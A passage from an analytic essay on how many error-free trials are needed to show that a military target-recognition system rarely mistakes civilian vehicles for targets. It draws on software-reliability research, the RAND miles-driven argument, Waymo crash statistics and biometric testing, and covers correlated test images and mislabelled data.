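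Catlin (1997), in *System Comparison Procedures for Automatic Target Recognition Systems*, applied Wald's method to MSTAR, an experimental US system for recognising vehicles in radar images. To choose the better of two versions, Wald's method needed on average about a sixth as many images as a comparison of confidence intervals. Choosing between versions is easier than showing that an error rate is very low, because every image that only one version gets right helps to show which is better, whereas the evidence for a very low error rate consists of long runs without errors. The Air Force evaluators working on MSTAR usually tested a version on about 300 images. Even if all 300 had shown civilian vehicles and the system had made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about one in a hundred.

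No sequential method can pass a recogniser on fewer than 29,956 clean trials at 95% confidence. A recogniser with an error rate at the limit has more than a 5% chance of completing any shorter run without an error, so a rule that accepted such a run would pass bad recognisers too often. The Wald test described above needs about 55,400 clean trials before it can pass a recogniser, because it also limits the risk of failing a good one. Sequential testing saves trials mainly by rejecting clearly bad recognisers early and by shortening long tests that allow errors.

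Sequential methods help less in field tests than in tests on stored images, which can be stopped at any time. The National Research Council favoured wider use of these methods in defence testing, but noted that they are hard to apply when testers must book soldiers and ranges in advance and get results analysed quickly.

### Testing only the hard cases

Testers could also concentrate on the civilians the recogniser is most likely to misidentify. If, as in the earlier example, flatbeds carrying pipes make up 1% of traffic and account for every error, testers need only show an error rate of at most one in a hundred among them. That takes 299 error-free trials instead of 29,956.

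The saving depends on knowing that the recogniser never misidentifies anything else. If the testers have to show that as well, they need many more trials, because ordinary cars are so numerous that even a tiny error rate among them would reach the commander's limit. Suppose the testers allot half the permitted errors to flatbeds and half to the other 99% of traffic. They then need 598 error-free trials with flatbeds and about 59,300 with other vehicles, twice the original total.

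Hard cases can still be very informative if testers know how good and bad systems respond to them. Kaur gives an invented example in which a determined search finds a failure in 90% of bad systems and 10% of good ones. A search that finds no failure is then nine times as likely with a good system as with a bad one. If testers were trying to tell an error rate of one in a thousand from half that rate, they would need about 4,400 ordinary trials without an error to get equally strong evidence. But a search that finds failures in good and bad systems equally often can't help testers tell them apart, however many failures it finds. To use this method on recognisers, testers would have to know how often a search finds failures in those that meet the error limit and in those that don't. Learning that requires recognisers whose true error rates are already known.

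### Tuning the threshold to pass

A recogniser that never declares a target is useless, but it will pass any test of misidentification. It makes no errors in 29,956 trials or any larger number, and the resulting bound on its error rate is valid because it never mistakes a civilian for a target. A misidentification test therefore has to be paired with a test of how many real targets the recogniser finds at the same threshold. The FIDO Alliance requires this for fingerprint and face scanners. The vendor sets one threshold, which stays fixed while testers measure both how often the scanner accepts strangers and how often it rejects owners.

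*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different way to handle the trade-off. Its example is software at a shop's self-service till that estimates a customer's age from an image. Mistaking a minor for an adult may break the law, while mistaking an adult for a minor only means a shop assistant has to check. The testers run the software on a set of minors, find the highest age it estimates for any of them, and set the threshold just above that. This guarantees that the software passes, because every minor in the test falls below the threshold. The testers then score it by the share of adults it can approve without a check.

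Applied to weapons, the method would set the threshold just above the highest score of any civilian vehicle in the test, then measure how many army trucks the recogniser still finds. This holds every recogniser to the same safety standard and compares them on usefulness. But the standard can make a recogniser much less useful. In one comparison, a neural network approved 51% of adults when the test included 60 minors, but only 5% when it included 1,550. A single bad record can also ruin the result. In a set of 215 photographs, one subject recorded as six years old looked 43 to the people who guessed his age. Including that record would have forced the shop to check everyone who looked younger than 43, rather than 29.

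Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test can make a system look more reliable than if the threshold had been fixed beforehand. The rule of three still holds, however, if the trials are independent and the only thing chosen afterwards is a single threshold on an otherwise finished recogniser. The true error rate at the new threshold can exceed *p* only if every civilian vehicle in the test scored below the level that a share *p* of all civilian vehicles reach. The chance of that is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as before.

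The rule of three fails once developers use the test data to choose more than one setting. Suppose they set a separate threshold for each of 144 combinations of distance, viewing angle, weather and time of day, placing it just above the highest score of any civilian vehicle tested in those conditions. With 29,956 civilian vehicles spread evenly across the combinations, each threshold rests on about 208. The next civilian vehicle in the same conditions is as likely as any of those 208 to have the highest score, so it has a one in 209 chance of crossing the threshold. The test would show no errors in 29,956 trials, and the rule of three would give a bound of one in ten thousand, but the true rate would average one in 209, nearly 50 times the commander's limit.

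A neural network has far more than 144 adjustable settings, so developers who train or tune it on the test images can get an error-free result that is almost no evidence of how it will perform on other images. To keep the bound valid, they should choose every setting using separate data and freeze the recogniser before running the test.

### Retesting after a fix

Suppose a recogniser misidentifies three of the 29,956 civilian vehicles. The developer finds that each of the three images shows a ladder on a roof rack, retrains the recogniser on more ladders and runs the test again, this time with no errors. The retraining may have improved the recogniser, but the error-free result doesn't support the usual bound, because the developer used the test images to change the recogniser.

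In an extreme case, the developer could leave the recogniser unchanged and add a rule that labels those three images civilian. The second test would then show no errors, but the error rate on the road would be the same. Retraining on ladders lies somewhere between that trick and a general improvement, and rerunning the test can't show where.

Using fresh images for each attempt solves only part of the problem, because a recogniser tested repeatedly can still pass by chance. If none of the fixes helps and it stays exactly at the limit, it has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. Testers can allow for this by dividing the 5% risk among the planned attempts, so that each of ten attempts would need about 53,000 clean trials. They also have to report the failed attempts, since a buyer who sees only the successful test will assume it was the first.

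The developer must not see the test images either. Under the FIDO Alliance rules for software-only products, only the laboratory has access to the software during the test, and it may not share the test images with the vendor. A military buyer could do the same, but would have to collect new images whenever the developer learned too much about the old ones. If the armed forces updated a recogniser every month and required the full error-free test for each version, they would need about 360,000 new trials a year.

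### What military acceptance tests demonstrate

Acceptance tests for military equipment usually establish a much weaker limit than one failure in ten thousand. The National Research Council's *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) reviews the Pentagon's standard for the hard plates that protect soldiers against rifle fire. For first shots, the standard requires 90% confidence that at least 90% of plates will stop the bullet. Testers shoot 60 plates with each type of bullet that the contract specifies, and the design meets this requirement if the first shot goes through no more than two. The permitted failure rate, one in ten, is a thousand times the commander's limit, and the required confidence is also lower. For a second shot at the same plate, the required share is only 70%.

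A test of 22 plates with no penetrations allowed would support the same claim as the 60-plate test, which allows two, but it would fail a good design more often. If 98% of a manufacturer's plates stop the bullet, the design has a 36% chance of failing the 22-plate test and a 12% chance of failing the 60-plate one. The council recognised that allowing two penetrations might trouble people. Older Army tests allowed none on the first shot, but used as few as three plates for a given bullet under normal conditions. If all three plates stop the bullet, testers can rule out only failure rates above 54%, at 90% confidence.

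The plates may be far better than the test can show. Manufacturers have reason to make them so, because a design that stops 92% of bullets meets the requirement but fails the test 87% of the time. The council also cited an Army statement that no soldier was known to have died from small-arms fire because the issued plates failed. The test is kept small because each trial destroys a plate and firing ranges have limited capacity.

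Budgets also limit tests of larger systems. The 1998 National Research Council report describes a test of the Longbow Apache attack helicopter in which the new and old models each had about 325 chances to fire. That was enough to detect an improvement of ten percentage points in the share of shots that hit. When a programme can't afford the calculated number of trials, according to the report, officials negotiate, and the test is likely to end up substantially smaller.

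Testers can sometimes check a limit of one in ten thousand, as they do with fingerprint and face scanners. At its strictest level, the FIDO Alliance requires 245 test subjects, because the laboratory can compare stored samples from different people, and 245 subjects make 29,890 pairs. Its standard of proof is lower than the commander's, since it uses the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, and pairs that share a subject aren't independent trials. Testers can't pair civilian vehicles with one another in this way, so each new trial needs another vehicle.

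## The miles-driven argument for automated vehicles and its lessons for weapons

Makers of driverless cars have to show that an even rarer event, a fatal crash, is rare enough. In the United States, about one person dies for every hundred million miles driven. The argument over how many miles driverless cars must be driven to show that they are safe grew out of older work on software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. These cars now have a long public record, which can be used to check how well experience on the road supports a safety claim.

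### Software for aircraft and reactors

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy and 114 years if they ran 10,000, but budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

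Developers hoped to shorten the wait by fixing each fault as it appeared, plotting the falling failure rate and projecting the curve forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. According to the fitted curve, the program would be good enough once its developers had removed 23 faults, but finding the last of these would require running the program for about 340,000 years.

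The curve is also unreliable near the commander's limit. It predicts a failure rate of 0.6 in ten thousand at the seventh stage, which would meet her rule. But that would require a twelvefold improvement in one step, when the previous three steps together improved the rate by a factor of only 3.4. A curve like this would give her only a guess at the failure rate, so a developer could not use it to replace 30,000 clean trials.

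Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees the software run for *t* hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failure. She would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on the next billion. By the same formula, the commander's 5,000 error-free images would give the recogniser only a one in seven chance of processing the next 30,000 without an error.

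An observer with good reasons to trust the software can end up more confident, but most of her confidence will come from those reasons rather than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, she wants even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. She must then more or less believe it can run that long before the test begins. They looked for reasons that strong in the developer's past successes, mathematical proofs and the reliability of the software's parts, and concluded that all of these together would still fall well short of what the most critical systems need.

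The commander's rule is far less demanding, since it permits about one misidentification a day on a busy road, whereas the flight program may fail once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli would class any system that fails more than once in a thousand hours as having low reliability. The test would also be short enough to run, because at a tenth of a second per input, the speed they assumed for flight software, a recogniser would process 30,000 stored images in 50 minutes.

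They did warn that testers must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looking back at their paper. They said cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts had shifted to whether testers could trust the test set-up and its record of right answers, which for a recogniser means the images and their labels.

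The figure of one in ten thousand also appears in the nuclear industry. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British guidelines didn't let anyone assume that a reactor's safety software would fail less than once in every ten thousand times it was needed. Designers who needed a safer plant had to add separate protection. The match with the commander's figure is a coincidence, and the same failure rate would mean more frequent errors for her, because a reactor seldom needs an emergency shutdown, while a drone may examine hundreds of vehicles a day. Later writers sometimes said Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed limit of about this size on what anyone can demonstrate. In 2011 they denied it, because what testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather.

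### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per hundred million miles, based on 32,719 deaths. By the same calculation that gave the commander's figure of 29,956 clean trials, a fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

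That is the best case, because even a good fleet will eventually kill someone. To estimate any rare rate to within 20%, testers need to observe about 96 events. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. (At one error in ten thousand, 96 errors take 960,000 trials.)

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers can take even longer. Suppose its true fatality rate is 20% lower. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the fleet about 99. Counts of that size typically vary by about ten through chance alone, so the test needs all 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the fleet's rate were only 5% lower, the test would need 215 billion miles.

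| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

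Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, or 21.9 million miles a year. This fleet would need about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to drive the three distances for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish a car's safety by test-driving alone before putting it on sale.

The number of trials the commander needs would rise just as steeply if her recogniser were only slightly better than her limit. With a true error rate of 0.8 in ten thousand, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 1.2 million trials for an 80% chance of passing.

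### Objections to the calculation

Critics, including Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, have objected to the fleet of 100 cars. In December 2025, Jones calculated on a mailing list for safety engineers that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow automated cars onto the roads in large numbers at all, a decision that must come before a fleet of 100,000 can exist.

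Strigini compared this with aviation. Accident statistics show that most large airliners have been safe, but a regulator has to decide beforehand whether a new type will be safe or will be one of the rare types that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the defects. This reply seems right, and the commander likewise has to decide before using a new target-recognition system whether it will almost never mistake civilians for targets.

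Another objection is that the calculation assumes a constant risk per mile, although software, roads and weather change. Strigini grants that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a check on the best case. If a company has driven too little even when every mile counts in full, its claim is too optimistic. This defense works against a company that claims too much, but it doesn't mean that 275 million miles would be enough in practice. Butler and Finelli noted that a changing failure rate takes even more testing, because testers have to estimate it at each point in time. Change can also make a car's record look too bad, since old crashes still count after the developer has fixed the fault that caused them.

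Jones also objected that the calculation ignores what people already know about these cars. For example, software doesn't get drunk, and he put alcohol's share of accidents at 30%. Strigini agrees that nobody would build such a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. He and his colleagues have reworked the problem to start from that confidence, using conservative Bayesian inference. They still find that strong claims are hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

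Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed for injuries and crashes, so it is less fair to criticize the argument for considering only deaths. A small fleet could drive some of these distances. But injuries are a good guide to deaths only if automated cars cause the two in roughly the usual proportion. A car that avoids nearly all minor collisions but, when travelling fast, occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian could have a good injury record and a bad fatality record.

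The huge totals also depend on assuming a small improvement. If a fleet's fatality rate were 80% below the human rate, a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that the fleet was safer.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its reductions in common kinds of crashes were large, so they became clear much sooner than a 20% reduction would have.

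*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A newer study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million miles up to September 2025. It has passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

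The researchers, who work for Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers in the same places at the same times of day. Waymo's crash rate was 82% lower for crashes with any injury (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%), 86% lower for those that set off an airbag (80% to 93%), and 90% lower for those with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%). Adjusting for place and time matters because people who drove where and when Waymo's cars do would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver.

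An outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar conclusion using the reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. The preprint, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that Waymo's cars crashed as often per mile as human drivers did.

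| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Waymo hit the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another car hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The same 50 million miles are enough to compare the automated vehicles' overall crash rate with that of human drivers, but too few to do the same for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. One crash with a pedestrian is compatible with a rate far below the human one or well above it.

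More miles have since narrowed some of these gaps. Waymo had logged 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. It reports seven injury crashes in its pedestrian category, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and nine in its cyclist category, compared with 65 expected. Even after this many miles, its reductions in head-on crashes that set off an airbag are not statistically significant.

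Deaths remain unsettled. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have averaged only about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as they are would have had a one in three chance of the same clean record. At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would bring about six. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because it judges that it has too few miles to test them. They fall within its category for serious injury or worse, which contains about three crashes where the human rate predicts 58. If none of the three was fatal, that would be strong evidence of a lower fatality rate. If all three were, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had about a 15% chance of doing as well. (This is a rough estimate, since the cities and years differ.)

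The comparison has other limits. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that a car is safe. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The whole record also comes from cars already in service. Waymo treats it as a check made after release and relies on a separate body of evidence, called a safety case, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. Its success on the road therefore doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock, who asked what anyone could know before release.

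### How weapons differ

Misidentifications can be much more common than road deaths, which makes them easier to measure. One drone that examines 500 civilian vehicles a day would see 30,000 in two months, and a hundred drones would see that many in under 15 hours. Mistaken engagements are rarer than mistaken target nominations, roughly as road deaths are rarer than road injuries. At the pace of US strikes early in the Iran war, 30,000 engagements would take nearly three months even if a single recogniser chose every target, and the strikes that the evidence was meant to justify would already have happened. Waymo's cars gather evidence every week in the cities where they will drive the following week, whereas in peacetime a weapon may gather none from the place where an army will use it.

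Crashes are also easier to count than misidentifications. A crash damages a car and usually involves somebody with a reason to complain, and US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Even so, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported when people are driving, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies don't have to publish their mileage, so the IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't require mileage but also doesn't show how often a company's cars crash.

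A recogniser's logs would show how much it had been used, the equivalent of miles driven, but someone would still have to find the errors in them. When software labels a passing car as a target and no one fires, there is no police report as there might be after a crash, and many mistaken strikes never become known.

Waymo started small. Its cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, and they stayed off freeways throughout the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. An army could begin with even less risk by flying the recogniser on unarmed drones over busy roads and recording what it would have attacked, whereas a car has to drive to build up a record. This option is probably the most useful lesson for the commander. But she would still need someone to establish what each vehicle really was, and the roads where her side can safely run such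 a trial may differ greatly from those where it later fights.

Road users rarely try to make a driverless car fail, and driving conditions change slowly enough that last year's record remains a fair guide. The US death rate per mile fell by 37% between 1994 and 2013, or a little over 2% a year. An enemy, however, has every reason to change conditions quickly. If its fighters learn that the recogniser ignores flatbeds carrying pipes, they may start using them. The army may then retrain the software or lower its threshold for identifying a target, and either step puts civilians who carry pipes at greater risk than the earlier trials suggested. The assumption of a constant error rate is already doubtful for cars, and it is very hard to defend for weapons.

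Civilians who bear the risk while evidence about a weapon accumulates also have less power to stop the trial than people exposed to automated cars. They can seldom put public pressure on the army that is watching them. Pedestrians don't choose the risk from automated taxis, as passengers do, but their government can order the cars off the road, and they may benefit later if the cars prove safer. Public reaction has ended such programmes before. Uber's collapsed after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Another company, Cruise, stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

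Strigini mentions another RAND report that favours introducing automated cars early because it would make roads much safer sooner. He notes that this policy raises ethical questions about shifting risk between present and future users. With weapons, the people at risk now and those who may be safer later could live in different countries.

Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because advanced technology that protects against the enemy also makes faults in the system more likely. A pilot whose aircraft has less reliable software but a better chance of surviving a missile gets both the risk and the benefit. A recogniser that fires sooner and errs more often may make the soldiers behind it safer, but it puts civilians at greater risk.

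## Repeated looks and wrong labels in test data

The figure of about 30,000 error-free trials assumes that each trial is correctly labelled and adds information that the others lack. Tests of recognisers commonly fail to meet both conditions, and either problem can make a large test nearly useless.

### Why images fail together

Suppose the commander's supplier returns with 30,000 images of civilian vehicles and no errors. The images show 300 vehicles, each photographed 100 times from a drone. If the recogniser correctly rejects a blue pickup in one frame, it will almost certainly reject it again half a second later, so the second frame adds very little evidence. Errors cluster too, because the images have so much in common. The pickup keeps its shape, paint and load in all 100 images. Images from one flight also share a sensor, with the same focus and smudges, and images from one day share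 the weather and the heat of the ground.

The usual scoring method does not account for this. According to Schachter's *Definitions and Performance Measures*, testers usually treat the same vehicle as a different target in each image where it appears, so detecting one tank in two images counts as two correct detections. This is harmless when comparing two recognisers on the same images, but it is a serious mistake when the number of images is used in the rule of three.

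### The effective number of trials

Statisticians describe the clustering with a correlation, *r*, between the outcomes for two images in the same group, here the same vehicle. When errors are rare, *r* is roughly the chance that the recogniser gets one image of a vehicle wrong if it got another image of that vehicle wrong. At *r* = 0 the outcomes are independent, and at *r* = 1 the recogniser gets either all the images of a vehicle right or all of them wrong.

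Score each image 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let *v* be the variance of one score. If the images were independent, the number of errors in a group of *m* images would have variance *mv*. Correlation adds a term for every pair of images in the group, which makes it

*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

The error rate measured on *n* images therefore varies by chance as much as a rate measured on only

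*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent trials. This is the effective number of trials. With 100 images per vehicle and *r* = 0.5, the supplier's 30,000 images are worth 30,000/50.5, or about 594 trials. The upper bound on the error rate is then about one in 200, which is 50 times the commander's limit.

A direct calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose 1% of civilian vehicles have a shape that the recogniser mistakes for a target in half of all images. The misidentification rate is then one in 200. A random sample of 300 vehicles has a 4.9% chance of including none with that shape, and in that case the supplier will see no errors however many times he photographs the 300.

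| Correlation between images of one vehicle | Effective trials in 30,000 images | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,075 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | 594 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the effective number of trials. Taking more images of the same vehicles helps little, because at *r* = 0.5 the supplier's 300 vehicles can never provide more than 600 effective trials, however many images he takes. To reach 30,000 effective trials, he would need 22,500 vehicles with two images of each, or 30,000 vehicles with one image of each.

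Larger groups of related images can reduce the effective sample size more, even when the correlation within each group is weaker. If the supplier collected all his images on ten flights, and two images from the same flight had a correlation of only 0.05, the 30,000 images would provide about as much information as 200 independent trials.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and an error-free test can't improve on it because *r* describes how errors cluster and the test has none to examine. Testers can lower the threshold until errors appear and measure the clustering there, but it may be different at the original threshold. The formula can also give a higher bound than an error-free test justifies. If half of all errors came from a few vehicles that the recogniser always gets wrong, and the other half were spread randomly across images, *r* would again be about 0.5, but 30,000 images without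 an error would support a bound of about one in 5,000. The commander can't tell which pattern she has, so she should use the higher bound unless the supplier gives her a reason not to.

### Frames or recordings

Testers have to decide what to count as one independent unit. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much that choice matters. They studied software that finds cars in data from LiDAR, a laser scanner used on automated vehicles, to see whether a threshold that keeps wrong detections below a limit in one condition, such as clear weather, still does so in another, such as rain.

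Their data came from two public collections of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes. The nuScenes part has 6,019 labelled frames, but these come from 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Consecutive labelled frames in a recording are half a second apart and show the same objects from almost the same position. The KITTI part has 3,769 frames from 45 drives.

Patel and Jung ran 240 comparisons. When they counted each frame as a unit, 168 gave a definite answer on whether the software met the limit in the new condition. When they counted each recording as a unit, only five did, all for a loose limit of one in ten.

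For a limit of one in a hundred, the method needs at least 299 clean units to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. Both collections have enough frames for this, but neither has enough recordings. For a limit of one in a thousand, choosing a threshold takes 2,995 clean units, and there are not enough frames either. Patel and Jung also set a target of one in ten thousand, the commander's figure, but fell far short of it. The rain data were even more limited, because the 968 frames came from 24 recordings.

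Their limit applies to the share of the software's accepted detections that are wrong, which is closer to the civilian share of nominations than to a misidentification rate. The problem of choosing a unit is the same for both.

Counting each recording as a single trial is strict, as Patel and Jung acknowledge, because it ignores real differences between frames. If the correlation within a recording were 0.1, the 6,019 nuScenes frames would be equivalent to about 1,200 independent trials, eight times the number of recordings. But a recording can also be too small a unit. Some nuScenes recordings are pieces of one longer drive, with the same vehicle, day and weather. A supplier could cut 167 hours of video into 30,000 clips of 20 seconds and call each one independent, and the commander would be no better off than when he counted frames.

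### Doing without independence

Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao (2022) take a different approach in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Their method lets an assessor doubt that test outcomes are independent without having to reject independence. She states how likely she thinks it is that the outcomes are positively correlated, along with her beliefs about the failure rate. The method then finds the lowest confidence in the software that is consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

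Their model uses two numbers, the chance *x* that the software fails a test and the chance *λ* that it fails the next test after failing one. If *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent. If *λ* is 1, every test repeats the outcome of the first, so the software passes all of them with probability 1 − *x*, however many there are. A recogniser slightly worse than the commander's limit would then pass any number of tests about 99.99% of the time.

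If the assessor has any doubt about independence, her guaranteed confidence rises at first as error-free tests accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. It falls because even a very good system should fail eventually, so a perfect record that goes on for too long starts to suggest a fault in the test. Salako and Zhao give two examples of such faults, test cases that are all easy and an answer key that misses failures.

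A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 4.7 in 100,000. If she gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, that bound rises to one in ten.

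Another of their examples happens to use the commander's limit. The assessor begins 75% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is below one in 10,000. (Her strong starting belief is why she can need fewer than 30,000 trials.) Their formula gives these numbers:

| Probability she gives to positive correlation | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
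|---|---|
| 0 | 20,500 |
| 1% | 24,400 |
| 2% | 33,200 |
| More than about 2.3% | No number is enough |

At 2%, her confidence drops below 95% again after about 66,500 clean trials.

This arises in the worst case, where software gets everything right or everything wrong. A recogniser that has ever misidentified one tractor and correctly rejected the next doesn't behave that way. Salako and Zhao similarly show that a few isolated failures can let confidence grow towards certainty, although each one also greatly increases the number of trials needed. Confidence also holds up if the software might have no faults, but they don't think that is a reasonable hope for the machine learning in automated vehicles, and it is no more reasonable for a recogniser.

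But the two faults they mention are realistic, and more trials of the same kind don't remove either. A supplier who photographs only clean, empty cars in a car park will get a perfect score at any sample size. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find the same rise and fall for software that sorts cases into two classes, as a recogniser does. So an assessor can calculate without the independence assumption, but to get a useful answer she needs evidence about how the testers chose the vehicles and checked the labels, strong enough to bring her doubt below a couple of per cent.

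### Why faces are easier to test

Face-recognition tests seem to contradict this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test of face-recognition software, and ROC (2025), an American vendor, quotes results from it at a false match rate of one in a million. The false match rate is how often the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people. If testers can measure an error rate that low, they should easily be able to measure a rate of one in ten thousand.

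They can do it by pairing stored photographs of different people, as the laboratories that certify fingerprint and face scanners do. With one photograph each, *N* people give *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 2,450 people give about three million, which is enough for a bound of one in a million. Nobody has to label each pair if the collection correctly records who is in each photograph.

These pairs aren't independent, because each photograph appears in 2,449 of them. Suppose one person in a thousand has a face that the software wrongly matches with one in a thousand others. The false match rate is then about two in a million, twice the limit. If the three million pairs were independent, the software would have a 0.25% chance of making no false matches. Its actual chance is about 11%, because the 2,450 people may include few such faces or none.

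Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, say that researchers have often overlooked this kind of dependence and very low error rates, both of which make it hard to know how uncertain a result is. One remedy is bootstrapping, which the FIDO Alliance's rules allow alongside the rule of three. Testers draw many new samples of people from the original group, with repeats allowed, and measure how much the error rate varies between samples. Sampling people keeps each person's pairs together. Bootstrapping fails when the original test has no errors, because every new sample will also have none.

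Biometric testers also use a rule of 30, which NIST (2015) describes as useful in a presentation. To be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one, a tester needs to observe at least 30 errors. A count of 30 independent errors has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5, and 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations, which is 9 errors, or 30% of 30. At an error rate of one in a million, this takes 30 million pairs, which testers can get by comparing about 7,750 people with one another. The commander would need 300,000 trials to estimate a rate of one in ten thousand this precisely, compared with 30,000 to put an upper bound on it.

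The errors have to be independent here too. Schachter's rock sets off 30 false alarms a second, so one second of video would satisfy the rule if each alarm counted as a separate error.

Testers can't generally pair civilian vehicles like this, so 2,450 vehicles give only 2,450 trials. Some recognisers compare each image with stored signatures of, say, 20 target types, which makes 49,000 comparisons. These don't add trials, because the commander's rule counts a civilian vehicle once, whichever target the software mistakes it for.

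One exception is what Schachter calls "fingerprinting", which is detecting one particular vehicle, such as the car with the bombers in it, rather than a type of vehicle. Fingerprinting software has to decide whether two images show the same car, so testers could pair civilian cars with one another just as NIST pairs faces. They could then support a very low rate for mistaking one car for another, but that rate would be per pair, and a drone that compares every passing car with a list of 100 wanted ones makes 100 comparisons per car.

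### Labels that are wrong

Suppose all 30,000 of the supplier's images are independent, but one label in a thousand is wrong, so that about 30 images marked "civilian" show army trucks. A perfect recogniser will call those 30 trucks targets, and the testers will record 30 misidentifications. The upper bound on its misidentification rate will then be about one in 740, more than 13 times the commander's limit. The test works only if the labels are far more accurate than the recogniser. A perfect recogniser has an 80% chance of passing the error-free test only if no more than about one civilian label in 134,000 is wrong.

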